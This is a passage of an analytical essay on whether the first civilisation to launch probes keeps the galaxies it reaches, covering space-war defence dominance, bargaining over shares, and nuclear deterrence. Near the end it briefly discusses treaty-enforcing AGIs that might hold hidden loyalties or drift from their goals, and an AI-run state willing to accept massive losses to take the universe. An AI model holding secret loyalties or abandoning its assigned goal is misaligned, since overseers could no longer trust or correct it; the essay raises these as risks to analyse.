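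The distance to the older civilisation matters little. Placing it 8 billion light years away instead of just outside our supercluster changes the latecomer's final volume by only about a factor of two. A more distant civilisation must have started earlier for its first launches to be visible now, so its lead grows in proportion to its distance. If the older civilisation had already been expanding for some time when the latecomer saw it, the latecomer would get less.

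Two older civilisations could trap a younger one between them. Olson calls a civilisation trapped if it eventually meets a rival's boundary in every direction it travels. With two rivals 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, the younger civilisation is trapped at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed. If the rivals are on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold falls to about 29%. At lower speeds, the younger civilisation reaches the limit set by cosmic expansion in at least one direction before it meets either rival.

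When civilisations launch from places far apart, a year's delay makes very little difference. If the older civilisation is 3 billion light years away and both travel at 99% of light speed, the younger one would lose about four more galaxies by launching a year later. Two rivals on Earth who knew about the aliens could therefore spend years negotiating with each other and lose almost nothing to the aliens.

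Olson's earlier model, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), includes many civilisations instead of two. They appear at random places and times, then expand until they run into each other. Olson measures first-mover advantage by dividing the average final volume of a civilisation that starts early by that of one that starts later with the same strategy.

In his main example, civilisations expand at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to make full use of the matter their probes have reached. They appear so rarely that an empty cube about 4.6 billion light years on a side would produce one every billion years. Even so, they would already fill about 88% of the universe. A civilisation starting today would end up with an average of 0.31 cubic billion light years, containing about 330,000 galaxies by Ord's count. A very early one would get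 several hundred times as much.

Olson chose these numbers to explore the model and doesn't present them as the most likely ones. The advantage is also large because the earliest civilisations in the model start about 6 billion years before the present. If a 300-fold advantage built up at a steady rate over that time, it would grow by only about one part in a billion each year.

In this model, a late start reduces a civilisation's share of space more if the civilisation is slow to use the regions its probes reach. Olson compares a strategy that expands at 50% of light speed and takes 10 million years to use each region with one that expands at 52% and takes 100 million years. The faster expansion wins more space for civilisations that start early, when most of the universe is still empty. For those that start later, the slower expansion wins more because rivals are closer and the small speed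 advantage can't make up for an extra 90 million years of building.

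## Can the first arrival keep what it has taken?

The shares calculated so far assume that an actor keeps whatever it reaches first. Nobody could enforce that rule across a galaxy, so it would hold only if taking a settled star required more resources than rivals had or were willing to use.

MacAskill bases his case for permanent ownership on this defence dominance in Forethought's essay on path-dependence. With enough of it, even a weak actor could hold its territory against a much stronger one. He acknowledges that defenders on Earth have never kept such an advantage for long. Castles and trenches worked well until attackers found ways around them. But an advanced civilisation might eventually run out of important things to invent. If defenders had the advantage at that point, no new weapon would end it.

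MacAskill describes what would follow if star systems were easy to defend, but doesn't try to show that they are. The first arrival would benefit only if defence were also strong soon after landing. Otherwise a rival could capture the stars early on, and the defenders' later advantage would protect the rival.

The expansion of space would eventually protect anyone still holding the Local Group from outsiders, but not from rivals within it.

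### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) worked out how a war between galaxies might go. He imagined the Milky Way defending itself against Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. He assumed that each side controls its whole galaxy, has roughly the same resources and has invented everything useful, and that nothing travels faster than light. He considered attacks with lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

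A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of its light. Millidge supposes that many Dyson swarms together could aim about 10³⁵ watts at one small region. Breaking Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, so the time needed is

10³² J ÷ 10³⁵ W = 10⁻³ s,

or one millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, gives "a few microseconds". Ten microseconds would take 10³⁷ watts, roughly the light output of all the stars in the Milky Way. The planet is lost either way.

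A beam also spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is about

r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the array that sends the beam. Millidge thinks arrays thousands of kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of his essay, objects that the beam would spread much further. The objection is right, although the review overstates the size of array needed. With infrared light of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius would take an array about 100 million kilometres wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot nearly 6 million kilometres in radius. Earth would catch only about a millionth of the beam's power, but that would still break it apart in about a quarter of an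 hour.

The review also argues that lasers spread across a galaxy couldn't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take up to 100,000 years. However, the beams would only have to arrive together, so the attacker could schedule the shots long in advance.

Old information is a more serious problem for the attacker. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can still hit stars and planets, because they follow predictable paths, but a habitat with engines could be almost anywhere. The table shows how far a target that changed its speed once, by one metre per second, and moved in a straight line would drift before the beam arrived.

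| Distance from attacker to target | Age of the aiming information when the beam hits | Drift from a change of 1 metre per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour | 2 hours | 7 kilometres |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 kilometres |
| 10,000 light years | 20,000 years | 630 million kilometres |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres |

In the last row, a laser with a 300-kilometre spot, firing a thousand times a second, would need about nine million years to cover all the places where one habitat might be. The attacker could widen the beam, but it would soon be too weak to do any damage.

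Fast projectiles carry sensors and small engines, so they can choose their targets and correct their aim near the end of the trip. But they travel slower than light, which gives the defender time to react. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99%, the gap would be 25,000 years. The defender only has to blind the projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, not destroy it. Space is so empty that the projectile will then probably hit nothing.

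According to the review, this push would be harder than Millidge suggests. In its example, a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of light speed is one light hour away, and the defender has to make it miss by 100 kilometres. The review's estimate is that this takes about 10²⁰ joules, spread over 4,000 seconds. But the projectile's light takes an hour to reach the defender, so without distant outposts the defender would have only a few minutes to act and would need about 20 times as much energy, or 2 × 10²¹ joules. Launching the projectile takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker still uses more than 50,000 times as much energy as the defender.

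An invasion fleet has to slow down to stop at its target, so most of its launch mass is rocket for braking. The exhaust points towards the defender, and Millidge expects a large fleet to spend thousands of years braking in full view. The survivors would then have to build industry in a galaxy where the defender already uses all the easily available material. He thinks invaders would be useful only late in a war, as small self-copying probes that settle in gaps left by bombardment.

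The attacker's best plan is to strike by surprise. It would launch projectiles long before firing its lasers, so that both arrived together, and aim first at the defender's sensors and weapons. It would have to keep firing blindly, because it would see no results for another 2.5 million years.

A prepared defender would move most of its industry from stars and planets to billions of habitats on irregular paths, each carrying its own hydrogen fuel. It would keep spare factories switched off and cold, place sensors far outside the galaxy, and hunt for enemy probes inside it. It would also hide enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack.

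A dense computing centre can run faster than a scattered one because its signals have less far to go, but it is also a much better target. Defenders can't wait for a laser attack before dispersing it, because they can't detect the beam before it arrives.

Millidge concludes that anyone attacking a prepared galaxy would lose more than they could hope to gain, so most galaxies would stay with whoever settled them. Wiblin agrees that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it. But Millidge expects short wars early on in galaxies that two groups of settlers reach at roughly the same time.

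### What if the rival is only a year behind?

The exception describes two actors from Earth whose equally fast probes set out, and therefore arrive, a year apart.

Millidge's prepared defender has already filled its galaxy and taken hydrogen out of its stars, and a leader one year ahead has done neither. Filling the galaxy would take at least 50,000 years. Lifting 1% of the Sun's mass off its surface would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 300,000 years, though burning some of the hydrogen along the way would make the lifting much faster.

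The first arrival has had time to grow, however. If both sides land the same payload at the same star, and industry there doubles every T years, the leader is 2^(Δ/T) times as large as the follower when the follower lands Δ years later. That ratio can be enormous even while the leader is still tiny in absolute terms. The table assumes a one-year lead and uses Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest and largest payloads.

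| Doubling time at the target | Leader's size compared with the follower's | Leader's industry, starting from 30 grams | Leader's industry, starting from 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 140 billion tonnes | 2 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, about the mass of the asteroid belt |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 123 kilograms | 2 million tonnes |
| 3 months | 16 | 480 grams | 8,000 tonnes |
| 1 year | 2 | 60 grams | 1,000 tonnes |
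| 5 years | 1.15 | 34 grams | 574 tonnes |

If machinery doubles every month and the payload is light, the leader outweighs the follower by 4,096 to one but has only 123 kilograms of machinery in a whole star system. The leader could probably destroy the follower's 30 grams if it found them. The follower's braking rocket would show roughly where the follower was heading, but the leader would need telescopes pointed in the right direction and a weapon.

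The follower can also attack before it lands, by braking some of its probes and letting others crash at full speed. At 99% of light speed, a complete antimatter probe weighing 3.2 kilograms carries about as much energy as 400 megatons of TNT, roughly eight times the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. With good enough telescopes, the follower could see the leader's landing from half a light year away, six months before it arrives. Its view would become more up to date as it approached, so it wouldn't have the aiming problem of a laser in Andromeda.

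The leader could respond by scattering its 123 kilograms as 4,096 copies of the original payload, each on a different asteroid. The follower would then need a separate projectile for each copy.

Dust is another possible defence, because both sides set out from the same place and so the leader knows which direction the follower will come from. Suppose a grain weighing a billionth of a gram is enough to wreck a probe. A screen as wide as Earth's orbit, with one such grain for every 100 square centimetres, would weigh about 7 billion tonnes. Industry that started at 30 grams would reach that mass after about 48 doublings, which would take 11 months at one doubling a week, four years at one a month, and 48 years at one a year. The leader would also need to spread the dust well outside the planetary system, so that it hit the follower before the follower slowed down. A one-year lead might therefore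 be enough to block the follower's approach if industry doubled every week, but not if it doubled every month.

A follower that arrived a year late could make up for the delay by landing more equipment. It would need 4,096 times the leader's payload if industry doubled every month, but only twice the payload if industry doubled every year. A leader that expected this could send a larger payload too.

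Better technology at launch might not help either side much. Forethought suggests that probes could build radio telescopes when they land and receive further instructions from home. Over a billion light years, a radio signal sent 10 million years after launch would arrive at about the same time as a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. If both home civilisations kept transmitting, both sets of probes could use designs up to 10 million years newer than the probes. That would give the follower plenty of time to catch up in technology, though its probes would still land a year after the leader's.

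### When does the advantage pass to the defender?

One researcher on space governance estimates that attack would be much easier than defence just after arrival. A leader with only a few years' start probably wouldn't have built a protective cloud of debris or other sophisticated defences. Fights between individual spacecraft would favour the attacker, and the result would depend mainly on how much each side had. This period might last about 20 years, until the first settlers could build a simple Dyson swarm.

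For two established star systems, the same estimate gives defence an advantage of about 5 to 1, and perhaps as much as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender with an equal star could use a fifth of its swarm's output to hold out against an attacker using all of its own.

Distance accounts for much of this advantage. An attacker 100 light years away can't know what defences its weapons will meet, and after they hit it has to wait another century to find out whether they worked. The defender can respond at once, using energy and material from its own system. Debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give some warning of the next ones. Repairing the damage would probably take fewer resources than sending more weapons. To gain anything, the attacker would also have to occupy the system, and the defender might have ships waiting outside to return and rebuild.

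These are sensible reasons to expect some advantage, but nobody has calculated the ratio from them. Millidge expects a smaller advantage between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. When a laser fired from 10 light years away hits, the attacker's aiming information is only 20 years old, compared with 5 million years for an attack between galaxies. Projectiles travelling that distance at 99% of light speed would arrive 37 days after the light from their launch. A Dyson swarm around a star like the Sun could deliver 10³² joules to a planet in about three days. A system that wasn't always ready could lose most of its industry in the first attack, so every owner would have to maintain its defences permanently.

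The 20-year figure should also depend on how fast industry grows. Growing from a 30-gram payload to a swarm with the mass of Mercury takes about 83 doublings, which would take 19 months if industry doubled every week, seven years if it doubled every month, and 83 years if it doubled every year. A simple swarm would take less time, but a follower one year behind would probably still arrive before the leader had finished building it.

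Suppose that during this early period an attacker needs only a fifth as much industry as the defender. If industry doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader only twice as large, so whichever side struck first could destroy the other. If it doubles every month, the same lead would leave the follower with far too little industry at the target, and the follower's best chance would be to strike with its probes before they land.

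If both sides survived until defence had a 5 to 1 advantage, the leader would have to be more than five times as large as the follower to drive it out. If both had stayed on the same growth curve, a one-year lead would make the leader that large only if industry had doubled at least every five months or so. At 20 to 1, industry would have to double in less than three months.

The follower could avoid this contest by landing somewhere else in the galaxy. If it settled 10,000 light years from the leader, both sides would have at least 5,000 years to build defences before their territories met. Defence dominance would then protect the follower's stars too.

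Millidge thinks a mature civilisation could detect and destroy any probe that began building inside its galaxy, but this assumes sensors and weapons throughout the galaxy, which the leader wouldn't have for tens of thousands of years. His conclusion therefore applies well to aliens who arrive long after a galaxy is full. Between rivals a year apart, a defender's advantage would more likely let each side keep the places where it landed, unless the leader had landed almost everywhere or won the early fights.

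### How strong does the defence have to be?

Suppose an attacker has to spend a times as much as the defender to win. If every actor can bring all its resources to the fight, an owner can hold out against everyone else combined when its share of the total is greater than

1 / (1 + a).

If attacking takes 5 times the resources of defending, an owner needs more than a sixth of the stars to be safe. At 20 to 1, it needs about 5%. A follower with 1% would be safe only if attacking took at least 99 times the resources of defending. A moderate advantage for defenders could therefore preserve a roughly equal division but still let a much larger leader take the rest.

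Distance makes it hard for either the leader or the defender to use all its strength at once. If each star system had to defend itself alone, six equal neighbours could overwhelm one at 5 to 1, and the attacker could then repeat this elsewhere. The defender would be much safer if its systems supported each other and could strike back at those the attacker had left exposed.

An attacker can gain from a war even if the attack takes a lot of energy. Suppose capturing a star takes the whole output of five similar stars for the length of the war, and the captured star will shine for another 5 billion years. The attacker gains energy overall if the war lasts less than about a billion years. Millidge's argument that war wouldn't be worthwhile must therefore depend on attacks usually failing, or on the war destroying most of what the attacker wanted. A defender facing defeat could also burn or scatter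 its fuel. Wiblin adds that other civilisations might see the war and intervene, and that an attacker might get what it wanted with fewer resources through trade.

According to the anonymous review, Millidge's argument is circular because it assumes equal sides. Equality does make it harder for an attacker to overwhelm the defence, but it doesn't decide the question, because launching a projectile and deflecting it take different amounts of energy whatever each side owns. Whether that difference is enough for the defence to hold still depends on how unequal the sides are, and a leader that controls most of a galaxy may be thousands of times as strong as the follower.

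### Concealment, numbers and unknown physics

An attacker could try to hide its projectiles by keeping them cold and dark, sending any waste heat away from the target, and using only sensors that don't emit signals. Millidge thinks defenders would probably find them anyway, because they would be larger than ordinary dust between galaxies and move much faster than almost anything natural. Gas and dust at the edge of a galaxy would also make them easier to see. He admits that defenders might still fail to detect them.

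Invaders might also find better ways to slow down than rockets. A magnetic sail can brake by pushing against thin gas, without carrying fuel. Millidge expects the sail to glow as it slows, which would reveal the ship. A different braking method, or a rocket with a very narrow exhaust beam, might be harder to spot.

Defenders can't easily hide either. The anonymous review points out that scattered habitats give off the same total waste heat as concentrated ones. Moving around still protects defenders from distant lasers, because the attacker sees only where they used to be. It protects them less against a projectile that can follow their heat as it closes in.

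An attacker could use large numbers of objects to defeat a defence that works well against one projectile at a time. In the earlier example, launching took more than 50,000 times as much energy as deflecting. If each projectile came with 1,000 decoys that took very little energy to launch and that the defender couldn't tell apart from it, the ratio would fall to about 50. An attacker with 100 times the defender's energy could then overwhelm the defence. A civilisation that began expanding a billion years earlier might have an even larger advantage, though the defender might have had millions of years to watch it coming.

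Millidge accepts that faster-than-light travel, time travel or unlimited energy would overturn his analysis. A wormhole, if anyone could make one, might let an attacker send a single probe and then bring in reinforcements immediately. Defenders could use wormholes to move forces too, so it isn't obvious which side would gain more. Predictions about weapons millions of years from now could also be wrong in basic ways. Before powered flight, some people expected aircraft to be stable platforms like boats, but aircraft turned out to need constant piloting.

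### What if the attacker only wants to destroy?

Most of the case for peace assumes that attackers want resources. In Millidge's example, an actor that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would do better to use its own galaxy than to waste material invading another. An actor that hated its neighbour might attack anyway. Millidge thinks it could bombard the neighbour almost indefinitely and, even without capturing anything, force it to use part of its energy for protection and to avoid stars and other fixed places.

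In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers "locusts", actors that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An actor that wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, wouldn't do this. Locusts would also be happy to build weapons forever, so their neighbours couldn't end an arms race by pointing out that it was wasteful.

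Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defence, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, actors with better values might have to spend much of what they own on weapons, or else prevent locusts from becoming powerful. He worries that prevention would require a dangerous amount of central control.

In a comment on the talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that defence would dominate in most respects at perhaps 80%, so he thought that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value, rather than most of it. That calculation assumes that everything is lost if defence doesn't dominate and almost nothing is lost if it does. It also doesn't cover the first years after landing, when attackers may have the advantage even if defenders have it later. Greenblatt agreed that serious precautions would be necessary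 if defence didn't dominate, or if nobody yet knew whether it did.

When another commenter asked for the reasoning behind the 80%, a reply in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk explained that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so the first owner could protect its resources with a small fraction of them, while an attacker would have to use far more. The reply also gave a major counterargument, which is that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. An owner would then have to use less efficient ones, and would lose output to defence even if nobody ever attacked.

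A Dyson swarm around a star is a good way to grow quickly, but the star's path is predictable, which makes the swarm easier to target. Scattering into mobile habitats would be safer but would slow the leader's growth. This trade-off would be a particular problem for a leader trying to pull ahead of a close rival.

The discussion also covered possible chain reactions, such as making stars explode or collapse into black holes. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if something pushed a small region into a lower-energy state, the change could spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One commenter in the thread put the chance that anyone could cause this at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had told them.

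Even if defence is dominant in the narrow sense that no attacker could capture an owner's stars, vacuum decay could still destroy them all. Greenblatt noted that an actor with few resources might be able to destroy everything this way unless someone policed every place where it could happen. The expansion of space would limit the damage, since even a bubble growing at the speed of light couldn't spread beyond the region that light can reach.

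The danger would give a weak follower a threat to use against a much stronger leader, and it would give the leader a reason to put safeguards in its probes before launch. Greenblatt pointed out that a race to launch would make adding them harder, because actors that stopped to prepare would fall behind.

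## Would rivals agree on shares before anyone launches?

Two rivals that divided the galaxies by agreement could avoid both a rushed launch and a later war over the same stars. They would have time to negotiate, because they would lose only about 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in ten years of talks. But they would need a split that both preferred to a race, and a way to stop either side from launching anyway.

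### A sure share or a chance of everything

In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for an early deal. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China could each promise that, if it won the race, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign, because they would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of everything.

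Whether rivals would agree on shares depends on how much each gains from extra galaxies. A utility function puts a number on how good an outcome is for an actor. Suppose an actor's utility equals its share of the galaxies, so that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. A deal that guarantees it 20% then has an expected utility of 0.2, the same as a 20% chance of getting everything, so the actor has no reason to prefer the deal.

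Suppose the actor's utility is √x, so that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. The sure share scores √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble still scores 0.2. The actor would accept a sure share as low as 4% instead of the gamble, because √0.04 = 0.2.

The next table applies this to a race in which one side has a 20% chance of winning and the other has an 80% chance. The last row uses a utility of x², which describes an actor that cares mainly about dominance and would get little satisfaction from half.

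| Utility | Least the weaker side would accept | Least the stronger side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20% | 80% | Nothing |
| √x | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| x² | 45% | 89% | No split satisfies both |

Actors that want galaxies for their own people's comfort should get steeply diminishing returns from each additional galaxy. Giving everyone alive today their own star would use less than a tenth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. But an actor that wanted as many happy lives as possible, or as many paperclips, might value the last galaxy as much as the first.

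MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the stronger side should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. If utility is the square root of the share, the deal raises the stronger side's expected utility only from 0.80 to 0.89, while the weaker side's more than doubles. The stronger side's returns would have to diminish faster than this for it to favour the deal as strongly as they suggest.

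Actors without diminishing returns can still gain from a deal if racing or fighting would destroy some of the prize. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Their chances of winning fall from 20% and 80% to 18% and 72%. Even with utility x, a deal could give them 18% and 72% of the galaxies and leave the other 10%, or 2 billion, to bargain over.

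*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy AGI in which each side can act now or wait for the technology to become safer. A winner-takes-all prize can make both deploy early even when both expect a net loss, which the paper calls the "suicide region". Sharing enough of the prize removes this region. If the winner has to give the loser a fraction S of the prize, winning is worth 1 − 2S of the prize more than losing. Giving away 20% reduces that advantage from 100% of the prize to 60%. If the sides instead agreed that one would get 80% and the other 20% whoever won, and both kept their word, winning would bring no advantage.

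### What happens as the winner becomes clear?

With square-root utility, a favourite whose chance of winning is p will accept no share smaller than p², so the other side can get at most 1 − p².

| Favourite's chance of winning | Most the other side could get |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | Nothing |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once someone has won the race to superintelligence, they no longer have an incentive to share. In a race for galaxies, uncertainty about who will win could last longer, because the first actor to get AGI might not be the first to launch probes at the highest safe speed. But if industry doubled every month, a six-month lead might make the eventual winner obvious long before anyone built a probe.

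Both sides must also hold roughly compatible beliefs about the odds. If utility is the square root of a side's share and each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no split will satisfy both. A deal can survive some overconfidence in this case, but it becomes impossible once both put their own chances above 71%. If utility is instead proportional to share and the race destroys nothing, no deal is possible when both are even slightly overconfident.

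A follower that knows it is behind may refuse terms that keep it there. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. He thinks the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The table implies, however, that a follower with almost no chance of winning should accept even a small share unless it can still hurt the leader.

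A trailing rival's position depends on how far behind it is. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. But the United States wouldn't become supreme just by getting there a week earlier, and China would probably keep its power if its AI always remained nearly as good. If both sides' probes were equally fast, a week's lead would decide who got the galaxies, even if it made almost no difference on Earth. A close follower could therefore feel safe on Earth and still lose nearly everything beyond it.

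Forethought's proposal to require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system would have to be adopted early for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few governments would object to such a clause now, because hardly anyone in space law is thinking about it. They also suggest limits on taking resources in space that would begin only after an agreed trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of Earth's. The space industry is already about 0.6% of the world economy, so its share would reach that trigger before it doubled.

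An agreement on shares would have to include everyone able to launch. If the United States and China spent a year settling their shares, a third actor with equally fast probes could launch during the talks and arrive first at every reachable galaxy.

### Why might a rival sign and then launch?

Rivals may both prefer a deal to a race, yet each may do better still by breaking the deal. Suppose two equal rivals with square-root utility agree to take half the galaxies each. The deal gives each a utility of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for an even race. But a side that secretly launches while the other waits gets everything, for a utility of 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

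*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma". Racing is so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. If so, one side could prevent the race by credibly promising to hold back as long as the other did. But according to the paper, probably no realistic promise could change the incentives of a state that believes its survival is at stake.

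A secret launch of probes looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because the probes fly away from Earth and need not endanger whoever sent them. It would become a trust dilemma if both sides believed that a hurried launch could release machines nobody controlled or would start a war.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. The confidence each side needs depends on its share. Suppose a side that cheats gets everything if the other doesn't notice in time, and nothing if the other does. Each side will then keep the agreement if it values its agreed share at least as much as the chance of getting everything by cheating.

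| Agreed share | Chance of detection needed, utility x | Chance of detection needed, utility √x |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% |

The side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, so the stronger side might be safer offering more than the minimum the weaker side would accept. For example, the weaker side might sign an agreement that gives it 20%, then break it because the share is too small.

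Inspectors would also have to detect cheating before the launch, because a rival with equally fast probes couldn't catch up afterwards. Limiting the number of launchers would help. With Armstrong and Sandberg's 165 billion antimatter probes and a limit of 1,000 launches a second, a side that cheated would have targeted only about 1.6% of the galaxies after a month, leaving the other side time to respond.

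A cheat would also need about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 16,000 years to accelerate that many one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed. Inspectors could therefore watch for large solar collectors in space, but these might be only millimetres thick and nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives about a 20% chance that someone could hide such a project, and even then not for long.

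In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. A likely reason is that a side that sees its rival about to finish may feel it has to act at once. Sharing the prize reduces this danger because neither side loses as much by coming second.

Governments are still discussing much simpler limits. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping agreed to have "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

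### Could AGI enforce the treaty?

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill draws on work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman to describe a stronger way to bind the parties. He begins with a single country that wants to preserve a constitution. The country trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then either puts the AGI in charge or designs all its military and police machines to obey the constitution, look for anyone trying to build disloyal machines, and consult the AGI when the rules are unclear.

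The country keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. The country can also reload the original to check whether later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. To check this, they would need to tell what an AI system is trying to do by examining its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. MacAskill expects future research to make this possible, at least in principle. He thinks both countries might want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of war or economic conflict.

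A treaty about galaxies would need an enforcer on every probe, since no one at home could act in time to settle a dispute millions of light years away. The two sides might build and inspect an AGI together, then put identical copies on all their probes. When the probes met, the copies would agree on the rules and could use them to divide the stars.

But the inspection might fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If the enforcer secretly served one side, the other would have given up its defences to an enemy. Inspecting every declared machine also wouldn't reveal undeclared ones, so the parties would still have to look for hidden factories and data centres.

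Neither country would want to show a rival how its weapons work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange secrets during a negotiation, report only the deal they reached and forget everything else. An AI inspector could report whether a weapon complied with the treaty without revealing anything else, but both sides would first have to trust the inspector.

An AGI enforcing the treaty might also reason its way to a different goal at some point over billions of years. The plan requires only that someone can build an AGI that keeps its goal, not that every possible AGI would. But a perfectly stable enforcer would also preserve any mistake in the treaty. MacAskill notes that the parties might prefer treaties that expire. Separate enforcers for separate territories would limit the damage if one went wrong, but would make disputes between the territories harder to settle.

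Another problem is that the parties have the most reason to sign before AGI, but the technology to enforce the treaty would arrive only afterwards, when the winner may already be obvious. Until that technology arrived, something else would have to hold the leader to its promise.

One proposal in Forethought's newsletter is to give America's allies kill switches, so that they could destroy American data centres if the United States stopped sharing its AI. The newsletter also mentions putting data centres where they would be easy to attack, such as in space. These measures would discourage the leader from breaking the deal, but only while it depended on those data centres. If it secretly copied its AI elsewhere, the kill switches would be useless. ASML's bargaining power would also last only as long as the leader depended on ASML.

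### What could a follower threaten after falling behind?

A follower has the most options before the leader pulls away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A follower could offer not to sabotage the leader in return for a guaranteed share. Once the leader has superintelligence, sabotage may no longer work, and nuclear weapons may be the only serious threat the follower has left.

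An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more in the AGI race than AGI itself. If the follower can still destroy the leader's cities, the leader can't safely impose its terms. By extension, the leader might have to respect the follower's claims in space.

A writer on space governance doubts that this would work for distant territory. A country shut out of interstellar travel couldn't convincingly threaten to destroy itself if it were denied half the galaxy. If it carried out the threat, its people would lose everything they had for places they would never see, and its leaders would lose power.

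The objection is strong against a threat of certain war, but a follower could threaten something that only risks war. Suppose attacking a launch site carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, in which the leader would lose all its galaxies. A leader with utility x should give up as much as 1% of the galaxies, or 200 million, to avoid that risk. To get 20%, the follower would have to create a 20% risk of war and accept the same risk for its own people. A follower might therefore get a small share through nuclear threats, but is much less likely to get an equal one.

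A country would more plausibly fight to protect its own launches than to make a rival hand over galaxies. Shooting down the follower's rockets would be a direct attack, and the follower could retaliate. The threat of retaliation might be all the protection the follower needed if both sides sent equal numbers of probes and kept the stars they reached first, since it would then lose very little by launching a year late. But if the first to land in a galaxy kept all of it, the right to launch second would be worth far less.

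The threat also depends on the follower's nuclear weapons surviving a first strike. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, lists several ways AI might prevent retaliation, including finding and destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once, disabling its command networks and improving missile defence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) warns that a large lead in AI could end the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

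*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more cautious. An attacker would have to find and simultaneously destroy all of the other side's missile silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines, or completely disable its command system. The post argues that an attacker with a large technological lead could do this, perhaps by filling the oceans with autonomous sensors, but that success is too uncertain to justify the risk.

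An AI-run state might accept more risk because, as a commenter on the post points out, it could spread its computers widely and restore destroyed AIs from backups. It might tolerate losing 99% of its side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and then take the reachable universe unopposed. Growing 100-fold takes fewer than seven doublings, or about seven months if industry doubles every month. The plan fails if the enemy also keeps 1%, since the two sides would then be equal again.

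Moving industry into space would protect a leader run by humans too, but its cities would remain exposed. The leader would still have much to lose from a nuclear war until most of its people lived elsewhere or it could reliably stop missiles.

Deterrence on Earth might not carry over to other stars either. The essay *Colder Wars* argues that mutual assured destruction won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Millidge's analysis suggests that deterrence could work in mature galaxies, where a defender could hide enough weapons to strike back. Young settlements would have fewer places to hide them.

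Once the leader's probes have left, the follower can't bring them back by destroying the leader's cities. The follower would have leverage only if the probes still obeyed orders from home, because it could then demand that the leader order them to hand over some of the galaxies. A leader that expected this could build probes that ignored later orders, but then it couldn't correct its own mistakes.

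### Launching before anyone knows what the galaxies are for

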